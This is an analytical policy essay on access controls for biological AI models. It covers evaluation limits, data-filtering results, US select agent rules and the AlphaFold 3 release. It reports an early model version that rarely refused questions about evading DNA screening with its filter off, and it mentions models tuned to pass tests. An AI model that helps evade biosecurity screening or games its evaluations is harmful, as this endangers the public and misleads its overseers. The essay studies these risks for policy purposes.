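A model that only a specialist can run is less of a threat than one that anybody can run, but AI agents, which are language models that can carry out tasks and operate other software by themselves, are narrowing the gap. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven agents could choose and operate suitable biological tools. The agents managed the initial steps, which might lower the expertise that an attacker needs. Lee and colleagues want targeted tests of whether agents can also do the design work. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 different targets, according to Owens. The company doesn't offer protein design for general use in its most capable model.

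*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI companies, warns that agents and biological tools may create greater risks together than either does alone. These combined risks are hard to capture in an assessment of a single model. They also mean that *l* isn't constant, because someone who downloads a model published today can still use it in 2030 with the agents available then. If agents keep improving, most of the expected loss will come late in the model's life, and a developer who judges the model by what people can do with it now will underestimate *l*.

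Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet on biosecurity-related computer tasks. But the laboratory study described earlier found no significant advantage on physical tasks. Some researchers argue that others have overstated how hard the hands-on skills are to acquire, and therefore how much that difficulty protects people. If they are right, *l* is higher than the laboratory study suggests.

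### A looser definition of danger means a smaller loss

The share of models that are dangerous depends heavily on what "dangerous" means. If a dangerous model is one that can design a pandemic virus, the share may well be zero, based on evidence from the National Academies and Chan and colleagues. If it is one that could help a skilled group with one step of an attack, all 13 Red tools might count.

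Even ordinary drug-discovery software can count as dangerous if the term is defined loosely. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers had a drug-discovery model list tens of thousands of potentially toxic molecules within hours. Such a list is still far from a weapon, and Chan and colleagues recommend that evaluators focus on capabilities associated with large-scale harm instead of treating every generative model as equally concerning.

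A looser definition raises *p* but lowers *l*, because helping with one step of an attack does much less damage on average than designing a whole pathogen. Multiplying the 23% from the loose definition by the full loss from a pandemic would therefore be a mistake. Anyone using the Global Risk Index to argue for a restrictive default tier needs to estimate the loss from the kind of tool that the reviewers marked Red.

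### Trying to estimate the loss

None of the few attempts to estimate the loss gives a figure for a single model. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* comes closest, converting the results of AI capability tests into estimates of average yearly deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers. The reviewers who gave their own estimates included six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events). GovAI presents the work as a demonstration of a method and says that the assumptions need better evidence. The estimates also cover only lone attackers, and a university's protein model might matter more to a well-equipped group.

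The Institute for Security and Technology also surveyed over 100 national security specialists. Bettelheim and Owens report that 70% of them thought AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. This result is less useful for the formula, which requires estimates of how much the risk increases and for which models.

An invented example shows how high *l* might be. In 2025 NTI ran an exercise for senior leaders about a fictional engineered pandemic that killed 60 million people. Suppose that each death counts as a loss of $10 million, so that the pandemic costs $600 trillion, and that restricting a harmless model costs its users $100,000 a year. For *l* to reach 86, the highest threshold in the table, a dangerous model would have to cause an expected loss of $8.6 million a year. It would do so if it raised the yearly chance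 of such a pandemic by about 1 in 70 million.

This calculation gives a definite answer only because it assumes a probability that nobody can measure. A given model might add a 1 in 70 million chance of a pandemic or a 1 in 70 billion chance, and the second figure would put the expected loss at less than a tenth of the cost of restriction. Many supporters of a restrictive start probably reason this way, and the threshold does seem easy to meet.

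The example also includes tiny chances of disaster only for leaving models unrestricted. Restricting a harmless model could, with a very small chance, delay a vaccine that would have stopped a natural pandemic. There may be 86 harmless models for each dangerous one. If the chance is 1 in a billion each year for each harmless model, and the natural pandemic is as bad as the one a dangerous model could cause, this adds $600,000 to the yearly cost of restriction. The total is then $700,000, and the dangerous model would have to raise the chance of a pandemic by about 1 in 10 million to justify restricting everything.

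This doesn't make the two risks equal, because managed access should stop more attackers than it stops vaccine developers. How much research it delays is an empirical question that matters as much to the result as the chance of an attack.

### Different rules for different models

Since *l*/*c* is so uncertain, rules that work well over a wide range of values are useful. The triggers in the last section's invented example are one such rule. They flagged 100 of 1,000 models, including 8 of the 10 dangerous ones. If no assessment arrives in time, the bars are as follows.

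| Group | Dangerous | Harmless | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 10 | 990 | 99 |
| Flagged models | 8 | 92 | 11.5 |
| Other models | 2 | 898 | 449 |

Leaving every model open is best if *l*/*c* is below 11.5, and restricting every model is best if it is above 449. Between those values, it is best to restrict only the models that the triggers flag. Someone who thinks *l*/*c* could be anything from 15 to 400 therefore can't choose between the two blanket rules, but can choose triggers with some confidence. This works only because these triggers predict danger well. If they were no better than chance, the threshold for restriction would be 99 for both flagged and unflagged models.

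The strictness of the starting tier also matters. Level 4, which requires grant documents, costs users far more than the email check at level 2, but it presumably also prevents more misuse. Suppose that level 4 costs users of a harmless model $100,000 a year and prevents 90% of the loss from a dangerous one, while level 2 costs $5,000 and prevents 30%. Assume the middle estimate of 84 dangerous tools out of 1,131 and, again, that no assessment arrives in time. Level 2 is better than open release if the expected loss from a dangerous model is more than about $210,000 a year. Level 4 is better than level 2 only if that loss is more than about $2 million a year.

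Between those two figures, a mild restriction (level 2) on every unassessed model is better than either a strict one or none. The range depends on how much misuse an email check would prevent, which nobody has measured. If the check prevented 2% of the loss instead of 30%, level 2 would be worse than open release until the loss passed about $3 million, and by then level 4 would be better than both.

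## Whether an assessment can show that a model is safe

The break-even calculation assumed that assessments always reach the right answer. Real assessments often can't, and the starting tier matters most when nothing can move a model out of it.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

The weakest and quickest kind of evidence is a paper review, in which an expert reads what the developers published about a model's purpose, training data and outputs. This can be enough for a narrow tool. Suppose a model trained on soil bacteria reads an enzyme's sequence and estimates the temperature at which the enzyme stops working. A reviewer can be fairly sure that it won't help anyone design a virus. General models are harder to review, because a list of training data is a poor guide to what a large model learned from it. Size is also a poor guide, as Aharony notes that larger biological models don't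 consistently outperform smaller ones. Worrying training data is a good reason to look further, but it doesn't show that the model works.

Computer benchmarks, which are sets of problems with known answers, can show, without new laboratory experiments, that a biological AI model works. Aharony cites a model trained only on sequences from before 2020. It predicted 66% of the common mutations that later appeared in the part of the COVID-19 virus that attaches to human cells.

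A low score is harder to interpret. Chan and colleagues warn that scores on written or computer tasks may not predict what happens in a laboratory, and that developers can tune a model to a test without improving the ability it is meant to measure. They also describe a benchmark on which a language model's readiness to refuse requests was a poor predictor of how risky its protein sequences were.

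Turner, who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, published a review in August 2026 whose main theme is the gap between test scores and real danger. It covers hundreds of papers, including work on benchmarks, trials with people, tests of DNA screening and experiments on filtering training data. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, one reason for the gap is that even benchmarks built around practical laboratory skills miss much of what makes real work difficult, so it is unclear what a near-perfect score implies. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews 210 AI safety benchmarks and gives another reason, which is that 79% of them reduce safety to pass or fail and ignore how severe a failure would be.

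*ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, recommends tasks that match the individual steps on a path to harm, so that evaluators can estimate a model's chance of completing the whole path. The result is closer to a risk estimate than an average score on unrelated questions, but it leaves out any step that has no task.

Expert testers can look for problems that no test question covers. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received early access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and reported preliminary findings four days later. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that rarely refused requests about evading DNA screening when OpenAI's separate filtering software was switched off. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Versions with the full safeguards had refused them throughout.

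A protein model has no refusals to test, so testers must be able to run it and judge its output, which Aharony thinks few people have the skills to do. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues wrote in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) that they knew of no published outside biosecurity assessment of any biological model. Two years later, Aharony still found little published work that directly measured these models' dangerous abilities.

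Trials that compare people working with and without an AI model resemble real misuse more closely than standard benchmarks do, and NTI considers them far more informative. But they are expensive, slow and ethically constrained, according to *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on testing when language models refuse biology questions. They also show only what those participants managed in the time they had.

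Laboratory validation, where scientists make a model's designs and see whether they work, is the most convincing evidence. The bacteriophage experiment showed that the Evo models can help write a working viral genome. But hardly anyone can run such experiments for the abilities that matter most. *So, you want to study the unknown?* (trying to think, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, calls laboratory tests of hazardous designs ideal for gauging harm but "completely off the table" for most institutions because of safety and cost.

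Researchers can test harmless stand-ins instead, but this assumes that the model does about as well on dangerous designs as on safe ones. That assumption is doubtful for Evo 2, because its training data included bacteriophages, which infect bacteria, but not viruses that infect humans. Its success with bacteriophages is therefore weak evidence about whether it would succeed with human viruses.

### Why a failed test proves less than a successful one

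One working design shows that a model can produce working designs, but a string of failures may only mean that the test was too small. Of the 285 bacteriophage genomes that the Evo team built, 16 worked. If the team had built only ten of them, chosen at random, there would have been a 56% chance that none worked, and an assessor might have concluded that the model lacked the ability. With 50 genomes, the chance that none worked would have been about 4%.

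Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what an AI model can do, but not an upper bound. A different user with more time or a better method might get more out of the same model. Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Opus 4, when it couldn't rule out the need for stricter protections despite extensive testing.

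When expert testers find nothing, that is some evidence that there is nothing to find, and how much depends on how often their search would succeed if there were something to find. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) applies Carl Sagan's line that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence to this case, which is a little too strong. The table uses the three estimates from the last section and assumes that harmless models always pass.

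| Models tested | Chance of danger before the test | After passing a test that catches 1 in 10 dangerous models | After passing one that catches half | After passing one that catches 9 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models like the 57 finalists | 23% | 21% | 13% | 2.9% |
| All 1,131 tools, higher estimate | 7.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| All 1,131 tools, lower estimate | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

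Among the finalists, a test that catches nine in ten dangerous models would miss 1.3 of the 13 on average. All 44 harmless models would pass, so about 3% of passes would be mistakes. The weak test in the third column barely changes anything. Nobody has measured the catch rate of any assessment of biological models. Assessors could estimate it by testing models whose abilities they already know. Until someone does, people can reasonably disagree about what a clean result means.

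*Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers might justify the claim that an AI system is safe, treats "it isn't capable enough" as a good argument only if the system falls well short of being dangerous, because people may improve it after release. The enzyme model above falls well short, but a model that narrowly fails a test of predicting viral mutations doesn't.

### What filtering the training data achieved

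The most careful test of filtering as a safeguard is *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, by Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues. The UK AI Security Institute published it in October 2026 with researchers at Oxford and elsewhere. It tested filtering on ESM-2, a widely used family of open protein models that learn by guessing hidden amino acids.

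The team trained versions from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all the data and others on data with viral proteins removed. The strictest filter took out every viral protein and its close relatives, while the mildest took out only proteins from viruses that infect people. Because the versions were otherwise alike, any gap in performance between them came from the filtering. Earlier evidence on Evo 2 lacked this comparison, since nobody knew how an unfiltered Evo 2 would have performed.

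Maiwald and colleagues measured three things, on viral and non-viral proteins separately:

- how well the model guessed hidden amino acids;
- how well it ranked mutations by their effect, compared with laboratory measurements;
- how well its internal workings revealed which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds.

Filtering made the models worse at guessing viral amino acids at every size, and worse at the other two viral tasks in the larger models. Performance on non-viral proteins hardly changed. On the mutation task, the correlation with laboratory results for viral proteins rose by 0.196 from the smallest unfiltered model to the largest, but by only 0.071 across the filtered models. For non-viral proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both groups. Filtering was therefore more effective and more selective in larger models.

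Further training on the removed data restored almost all of the lost performance at modest cost, although the cost rose with model size.

Most of the decline in the average came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. In the largest model, this was the only family for which the team could be confident that mutation predictions got worse. A fall in average viral performance therefore does not mean that performance fell for every dangerous virus.

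The study used one kind of model, trained once per version. It measured ability on viral proteins, and Maiwald and colleagues stress that no benchmark yet connects such scores to biological risk. One finding does support data controls such as the Biosecurity Data Levels. When the filter removed only some virus families, the models got worse mainly on those families, so they seem to need data on a family to become good at it.

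### A clearance covers one version, used in one way

Clearing a filtered protein model doesn't clear its fine-tuned versions. At levels 2 to 4 of the NTI table, the developer knows who has the weights and a licence binds those users, so a clearance can cover only the assessed version and require a new assessment for any later one. At level 1, anyone can download the model and nobody tracks who has it. Moving a model to level 1 in effect clears every version anyone makes of it, so the assessor has to judge what the model could become. Filtering can therefore justify a lower tier among levels 2 to 4, but it is weak support for level 1 unless the missing ability is harmless or already public.

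A model can also become more dangerous without any change to its weights, because better AI agents make it easier to use. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants evaluators to test agents and tools together and to keep reassessing them.

Testing a biological model together with AI agents is sensible but hard to do for every model. New agents appear every few months, so a combined test soon goes out of date, and the number of possible combinations is enormous. The Forum sets aside many analytical tools, such as those for harmless classification or quality control. An assessor could similarly limit combined tests to models that help design or modify something biological.

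### How much proof is enough

No assessment can prove that a model is harmless, so a tier scheme needs a standard short of proof. Three standards are workable, and each suits a different starting tier.

| Standard for open release | What meets it | Starting tier it favours |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence of danger | Nobody has found anything worrying | Permissive, because an unexamined model already meets it |
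| Low probability of danger | An estimate below a stated limit | Restrictive for advanced models, permissive for types that are nearly always harmless |
| No more dangerous than public tools | Similar abilities to models that anyone can download | A provisional tier that depends on how new the model's abilities are |

A standard of "no evidence of danger" is easy to apply, but it rewards developers for not looking hard. If unassessed models started in a restrictive tier, a developer could meet this standard by commissioning the weakest possible test and finding nothing, then publish the model. To prevent this, the regulator would have to specify the test, and would then in effect be requiring a low probability of danger.

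The last section's formula shows how low *p*, the probability that a model is dangerous, must be. If nobody will examine the model again, releasing it causes an average loss of *p* × *l* a year, and restricting it causes an average loss of (1 − *p*) × *c*. Release is better when *p* is below *c*/(*l* + *c*). If the loss from leaving a dangerous model open is 20 times the loss from restricting a harmless one, the limit is about 4.8%. To get below that, a model like the 57 finalists would need to pass the test that catches nine in ten dangerous models. A typical model would need to pass only the test that catches half, using the higher estimate for the whole catalogue. If the ratio is 1,000, the limit is 0.1%, and no result in the table is quite low enough.

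The weakness is that the probabilities are guesses. The numerical limits companies have set are for things they can count. Under xAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a model could be released if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. That is easy to check, but a 5% answer rate isn't a 5% chance of harm, and there is no equivalent measure for a model that doesn't answer questions. An assessor of biological models would probably have to ask several experts for estimates and publish the range.

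An assessor can avoid much of this difficulty by running the new model and a public one on the same benchmark. The gap between the benchmark and real-world risk then matters less, because it is the same for both models. Pannu and colleagues also want evaluators to consider what a model adds to existing technology.

The standard can drift. If each new model may be 5% better than the best public one, ten releases would make the public tools 63% better without any model failing. Regulators could prevent this by comparing new models with a fixed list of models and changing the list only after a review.

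What counts as already available is also becoming less clear. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) asked AI coding agents to rebuild published biological tools without internet access, using training data, a fixed budget and a limited description of each tool. The agents did well on some tools and poorly on a highly complex one, though they may have remembered parts of the published tools from their own training. If agents can rebuild a model from its paper, restricting the weights protects little. Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that developers should be more careful about what they publish, though this could also be a reason to release the model.

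### Clearance by lapse of time, and expiry dates

A scheme could also clear models by lapse of time, so that a restricted model would become open automatically after, say, a year unless someone had found a problem. This would release harmless models, such as doctoral projects, that nobody gets round to assessing, and it would press assessors to examine the worrying models first.

The objection is that a year without an assessment isn't evidence of safety, because an unexamined model is as likely to be dangerous as it was when its developers finished it. Each year of restriction prevents a year of harm if the model is dangerous and loses a year of use if it is harmless, so if the first year was worthwhile, a second is too, unless something has changed. If comparable models have become public, that is a good reason to open the model, but it depends on comparing their abilities, however much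 time has passed. Better AI agents may also have made the model more dangerous in the meantime.

Letting a default placement lapse when no reviewer objects in time makes more sense if the clock starts only when the developer submits a complete file, covering data, test results and intended use. The reviewer then has a fair chance to object. An overworked reviewer would still let most models through unread, so the rule is safest for models that show no worrying features, or for moves down a single tier.

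With an expiry date, by contrast, a clearance ends after a fixed period unless someone renews it. Evidence about AI goes out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined transcripts from a 2025 trial in which language models gave novices little help with laboratory work. The models had often given wrong advice, and newer ones were more accurate. The trial's result was therefore partly due to the limits of the 2025 models, so a clearance that relied on it would need to be reassessed.

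Hosted models can change even faster. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports repeated tests of the same models over about a month. The share of harmless biology questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to about 57% in early November. Downloaded weights don't change like this, but the agents and data that people combine with them do.

The main objection to expiry dates is that they can't recall copies of a model already cleared for level 1. Renewals also take up assessors' time. If clearances last two years and assessors can handle 100 models a year, they can keep at most 200 clearances current, and doing so would leave no time to assess new models. The scheme's rules must also set a level for models whose clearance runs out before anyone has reviewed them, just as they must for models that have never been assessed.

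Expiry dates are therefore most useful at levels 2 to 4, where the developer can still change who gets the model. For open models, the effort would be more useful before release. Some events could also prompt a review before an expiry date, such as a new version trained on viral data or a new agent that can operate the model unaided.

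## Whether a restrictive start slows computational biology

The break-even calculation used an invented figure of $100,000 for *c*, the yearly cost of restricting a harmless model. Critics often call this cost a "chilling effect", a term that covers at least four different losses. Evidence of one loss is weak evidence of the others.

### Four losses that "chilling" lumps together

| Loss | What happens | What would show it | What could look the same |
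|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | A researcher gets the model, but later | Longer waits before first use than for similar open models | Projects that ran late for other reasons |
| Projects never begun | A researcher gives up or picks another subject | Fewer new projects on restricted models, at equal funding | A subject going out of fashion |
| Work moving abroad | A group in another country does the work instead | Other countries' share of papers rising faster in the restricted area than outside it | Other countries' science growing generally |
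| Concentration | Rich institutions keep access and others lose it | Fewer institutions publishing, or the largest ones publishing a bigger share | Computing costs that shut out small groups anyway |

A delay ends when the user gets the model. Work that moves abroad may do little harm to world science, but the restricting country loses the research and some of the protection, because its rules no longer cover the work. Projects never begun could be the largest loss, and they are the hardest to see because nobody publishes papers about them. Research can also become more concentrated even if the total amount doesn't fall.

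Delays can also prevent projects from starting. In *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018) report hearing that slow reviews may lead researchers to switch to subjects that need no review.

### What US pathogen controls did to research

The closest measured case is the US regime for "select agents", a government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 required laboratories holding these agents to register and anyone handling them to pass a security check. By the end of 2012, the regime covered over 400 facilities and more than 13,000 approved people.

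In 2010 Dias and colleagues published a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on the rules' effects. According to Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, they counted research papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after 2002, leaving out papers the rules couldn't affect, such as reviews. They then divided the counts by the research funding recorded in two databases. For comparison, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that isn't on the list.

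| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper | Rise compared with *Klebsiella* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times | 3.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times | (control) |

The last two columns follow from the first two. If the rules caused the whole difference from *Klebsiella*, a fixed budget would have funded about a third fewer Ebola papers and nearly three quarters fewer anthrax papers than it would have without the rules.

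The study's estimate of how much the rules reduced papers per dollar is probably too high. Morse points out that the study didn't consider what kind of research people were doing, and animal experiments in high-containment laboratories are expensive. Funding also rose after the anthrax letters of 2001. Because papers come out after the funding that pays for them, and some of that funding may go to buildings and equipment, papers per dollar could have fallen for a while without any new rules.

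The gap between anthrax and Ebola is also hard to explain, because the same laws covered both. Perhaps Ebola laboratories already had tight security, so the rules added less, or perhaps anthrax received more of the new funding. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

The study's other results are less negative. The yearly number of papers on the two organisms increased markedly after the rules took effect. New scientists entered the field even after allowing for the extra funding, though many didn't stay. More institutions took part than before, so the research became less concentrated. International collaboration declined for anthrax but not for Ebola. These results don't rule out projects that were never begun, because a count of published papers can't include them, and the field might have grown faster without the rules.

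In phone interviews, scientists told Dias and colleagues that their partnerships had survived but that collaboration had become slower and more tedious, especially with foreign partners. Nearly all complained about paperwork. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, over 20% of select agent researchers said the rules were affecting their ability to collaborate, and about 40% said they had spent research money on required security upgrades. Yet in a later survey, 93.4% of respondents agreed that these agents should be regulated, so complaints about these burdens shouldn't be read as opposition to all regulation.

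The evidence that work moves abroad is only anecdotal. Berger and colleagues heard of institutions that gave up select agent research because of the expense, and of trained people who might take their skills overseas. They spoke to a limited number of people and didn't try to estimate how common these losses were. They also found few if any figures on the indirect effects, 16 years after the 2002 law.

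### What carries over to software

A restrictive start would burden each person less than the select agent rules do. A laboratory holding the most dangerous agents needs three physical barriers, intrusion alarms and a plan for armed or other responders, while a protein model needs at most a login page and someone to read applications. But the select agent rules cover only listed organisms, whereas a restrictive start would cover every unassessed model and so affect many more people.

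Berger and colleagues report that the burden of a review policy depends on how many proposals someone has to review, not just how many turn out to be covered, and that documenting an exemption also takes work. A trigger scheme that flags 100 models in 1,000 still requires the developers of the other 900 to check their models and record the result. If that takes half a day per model, the unflagged models take up 450 working days, though restricting them would be a much greater burden.

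The 2005 select agent rule also applied the same controls to every agent on its list, and scientists complained that this made the less dangerous ones hard to study. In 2010 the president ordered officials to identify the agents that posed the greatest risk, and they chose 13, about a fifth of the list, for stricter requirements. Regulators who begin with one strict tier for all biological models can probably expect the same complaint.

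### AlphaFold 3 in 2024

AlphaFold 3 is the best-documented case of a restriction on a biological AI model itself. *Nature* published the paper on 8 May 2024 with pseudocode, which outlines the algorithms but can't be run. Google DeepMind offered a free server for non-commercial use, with a daily cap and a fixed list of molecules, and researchers soon protested about both limits. According to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*, DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs was meanwhile using the model to design drugs, for itself and with pharmaceutical partners.

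Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues quickly protested in an open letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, estimating that turning the pseudocode into working code would take months. More than 650 scientists had endorsed it by 16 May, and GEN counted more than 1,000 by the end of the month. Google DeepMind raised the daily cap from 10 jobs to 20. After the first 500 signatures, its researchers promised on social media to release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months.

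*Nature*'s editor in chief defended the journal's decision in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024), saying that it considers many factors, including biosecurity, when code isn't openly available. But the developers had already consulted more than 50 experts, and John Jumper, one of the paper's senior authors, reportedly said they had concluded that the benefits to science far outweighed the added biosecurity risk. AlphaFold 3 had therefore been assessed, and its developers thought it was safe enough. The restriction probably had more to do with the drug business than with safety.

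Other teams didn't wait for Google DeepMind to release AlphaFold 3's code. On 9 September 2024, the start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1, a model with similar abilities, which anyone could use through a free web page, even commercially (*Introducing Chai-1*, 2024). It also released the weights. On 11 November, Google DeepMind kept its promise and released AlphaFold 3's code and weights for academic use, according to an update to Google's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules* (2024). This was six months and three days after the AlphaFold 3 paper.

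On 5 December a team at MIT presented Boltz-1, which had taken four months to build. The team published the model with its training code and allowed commercial use. MIT News' *MIT researchers introduce Boltz-1, a fully open-source model for predicting biomolecular structures* reports that the limits on AlphaFold 3 had set off a global race to build a version for commercial use. *AI-enabled protein design facilitates future plant research and crop breeding*, a 2026 review, lists two more rebuilds of AlphaFold 3, HelixFold3 and Protenix, from the Chinese companies Baidu and ByteDance.

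### What the restriction cost

Academics waited 187 days for the AlphaFold 3 weights, and how much the delay hindered them depended on their work. Roland Dunbrack, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, told GEN that a cell biologist interested in one pair of proteins could get by with the server, but that someone developing new methods needed to run large numbers of predictions. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University said that many people had spent time working out when AlphaFold 2 succeeds and fails. Outside researchers could not do the same for AlphaFold 3 without the weights.

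The rebuilding also took effort. MIT Jameel Clinic's *Introducing Boltz-1* names 11 team members. If all of them had worked full time for the four months, they would have spent 44 person-months on one of several rebuilds. Not all of this effort was wasted. Companies were still shut out after November, so some teams would have built their own versions anyway, and they made improvements. *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* reports that 97% of the structures from a variant called Boltz-1x passed a set of physical plausibility checks, against about 58% for AlphaFold 3.

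Vetting itself seems to have delayed academics very little. Tom (2024), writing to a mailing list on the day of the release, reported that getting the weights meant filling in a form and waiting two or three days for approval. Nearly all of the delay came from the months before the form existed. Under a restrictive start, users of a model from a group with no vetting system would be in the same position as academics that May, with no way to apply for access.

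Managed access also allowed the kind of outside checking that the protesters wanted. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) compares AlphaFold 3's results on different kinds of computer chip, and its data and code are public. However, the weights still come only from Google DeepMind, and the AlphaFold 3 outputs in the study had to be published under terms that limit them to non-commercial use.

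### How much time it bought

The release dates suggest that a restriction may not keep an ability out of circulation. Chai-1 came out four months after the paper. If a public equivalent appeared as quickly for a model awaiting a six-month assessment, it would be available before the assessment finished. That would move the model from the last column of the break-even table to the column for assessments that never come in time. On the higher estimate for the whole catalogue, a dangerous release would then have to do 12.5 times as much damage as a needless restriction, instead of 1.25 times, for the restriction to break even.

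The copies of AlphaFold 3 may not have been quite as good as the original, but any lead it kept was in particular tasks. The Boltz-1 paper found that differences between AlphaFold 3, Boltz-1 and Chai-1 were mostly too small to be sure of. However, *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches* found AlphaFold 3 generally better than the other two at predicting how antibodies and immune-cell receptors bind their targets, which matters for vaccines. *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* puts the next version, Boltz-2, slightly below AlphaFold 3, while *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* says Boltz-2 does notably better, particularly on antibodies.

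AlphaFold 3 was unusually easy to copy, however. Its developers had published the method in detail, drug companies wanted a copy, and training data was available from the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of molecular structures. Restricting a model trained on one laboratory's unpublished measurements might delay copies by years.

AlphaFold 3 shows how quickly rivals in several places can build alternatives to a restricted model, which is unsurprising in a field with tools from 76 countries. It doesn't show that researchers themselves moved abroad, and Baidu and ByteDance might well have built their models anyway.

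### Which groups can run managed access

Carter and Butchello based their framework partly on six case studies of organisations that had set up managed access or were considering it. Two were US national laboratories. One shares its generative design systems with vetted collaborators and reported no difficulty with staff, computing costs, vetting or licences. The other runs a detailed epidemic model for federal agencies only and had few problems with resources.

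The smaller organisations had a harder time. One had built a tool to test whether DNA suppliers' screening can catch AI-altered sequences. It had spent staff time planning access, and expected to spend more vetting each user and to pay legal fees for data agreements and export controls. A small foundation that shares datasets with AI developers had spent significant time and money on licences because its contributors wanted different terms. It also had continuing hosting fees. It hadn't yet needed to vet strangers because it mostly worked with people it knew. The staff turnover typical of a university group would not make this work easier.

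The six interviews include no cost figures, so they can't show how large the burden is, but they suggest that it falls mostly on small organisations. Complying with a rule that every unassessed model must start at level 3 would be routine for a national laboratory but might stop a three-person group from sharing its model at all. The pathogen rules didn't concentrate research in large organisations, but they came with a lot of new money, and a tier scheme for software may not.

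A restrictive start could also make it harder to publish. The laboratory with the epidemic model said that very few journals would publish its results without open access to the model. *Nature* made an exception for Google DeepMind, and both AlQuraishi and Wankowicz complained to GEN that academics faced a stricter standard than companies. If unassessed models had to start under restriction and journals didn't change their policies, university groups could be barred from releasing their models and unable to publish papers about them, which could hurt a doctoral student more than any delay.

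### Which users get through the checks

The checks in the NTI framework rely on evidence such as an institutional email address, a publication record or a grant, which is easier to supply from a well-known university. Suppose a virologist has just joined a new public laboratory in a poor country. The laboratory has no website, its staff use free webmail accounts, and the health ministry funds its work directly rather than through grants. She may have a better reason to use a virus model than most applicants, but her application would look weaker than nearly all of theirs. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that tests of legitimacy are often biased against newer, poorer and unconventional organisations, particularly in the Global South.

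Paper credentials also do little to stop dishonest people. The select agent rules arose partly from a 1995 case in which Larry Wayne Harris, an American with ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a culture collection. When the collection asked for evidence that he ran a laboratory, he faxed some on falsified letterhead, and it shipped the vials. Morse recounts that staff became suspicious only when Harris phoned to complain about slow delivery and talked about his planned experiments.

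Harris passed the document check but was caught through a conversation, and a conversation would probably also help the virologist. One person interviewed for the NTI framework wanted a human to make these decisions for this sort of reason. The framework lets developers accept a reasonable explanation in place of standard credentials. But conversations take staff time, which small groups lack, and a reviewer in a hurry may just trust familiar names.

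Some users might not apply at all. Interviewees warned that scientists in other countries could find it difficult to use a platform run by the US government. One said some scientists might not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. Scientists who don't apply would be missing from the developer's records, so a low rejection rate wouldn't show that the checks were fair.

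### Whether a hosted service widens access

Carter and Butchello also argue that managed access can help poorer users. Downloading a model is only useful to people with the computing power and skill to run it. A hosted service removes the need for both, so a restricted model with a good web page may reach more people than an open model without one. Their example is the Galaxy Hub, a service for running bioinformatics tools.

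The AlphaFold server suggests that a hosted service can widen access for people who only want a model's predictions while narrowing it for people who want to change the model. Google designed the server for biologists regardless of their computing resources or knowledge of machine learning, and Dunbrack's cell biologist could use it from the first day, but Dunbrack's own kind of research was stuck until November. Some services let users fine-tune a model on their own data without seeing the weights, which would meet part of the needs of people who want to change it.

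But the wider access comes from the hosting, and a developer can host a model and also publish its weights. The argument therefore supports restriction only where a model gets hosted because it is restricted. That could happen if funders offered cheap or free computing to developers who follow managed access procedures, as Carter and Butchello propose. A small group could then host its model, which would serve its users better than a download link. If a rule required restriction but nobody paid for the server, those users would have neither the hosted model nor the weights.

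### How to measure the effect on biological AI

None of this evidence measures how access controls affect research with biological AI models. The pathogen study is about laboratories, AlphaFold 3 is one well-known product that a company restricted, and the NTI interviews are mostly with people who run resources, not people who gave up on using them. Curtis and colleagues did survey protein designers, but they asked whether the designers believed developers' safety reasons for withholding models, not whether they had dropped any work.

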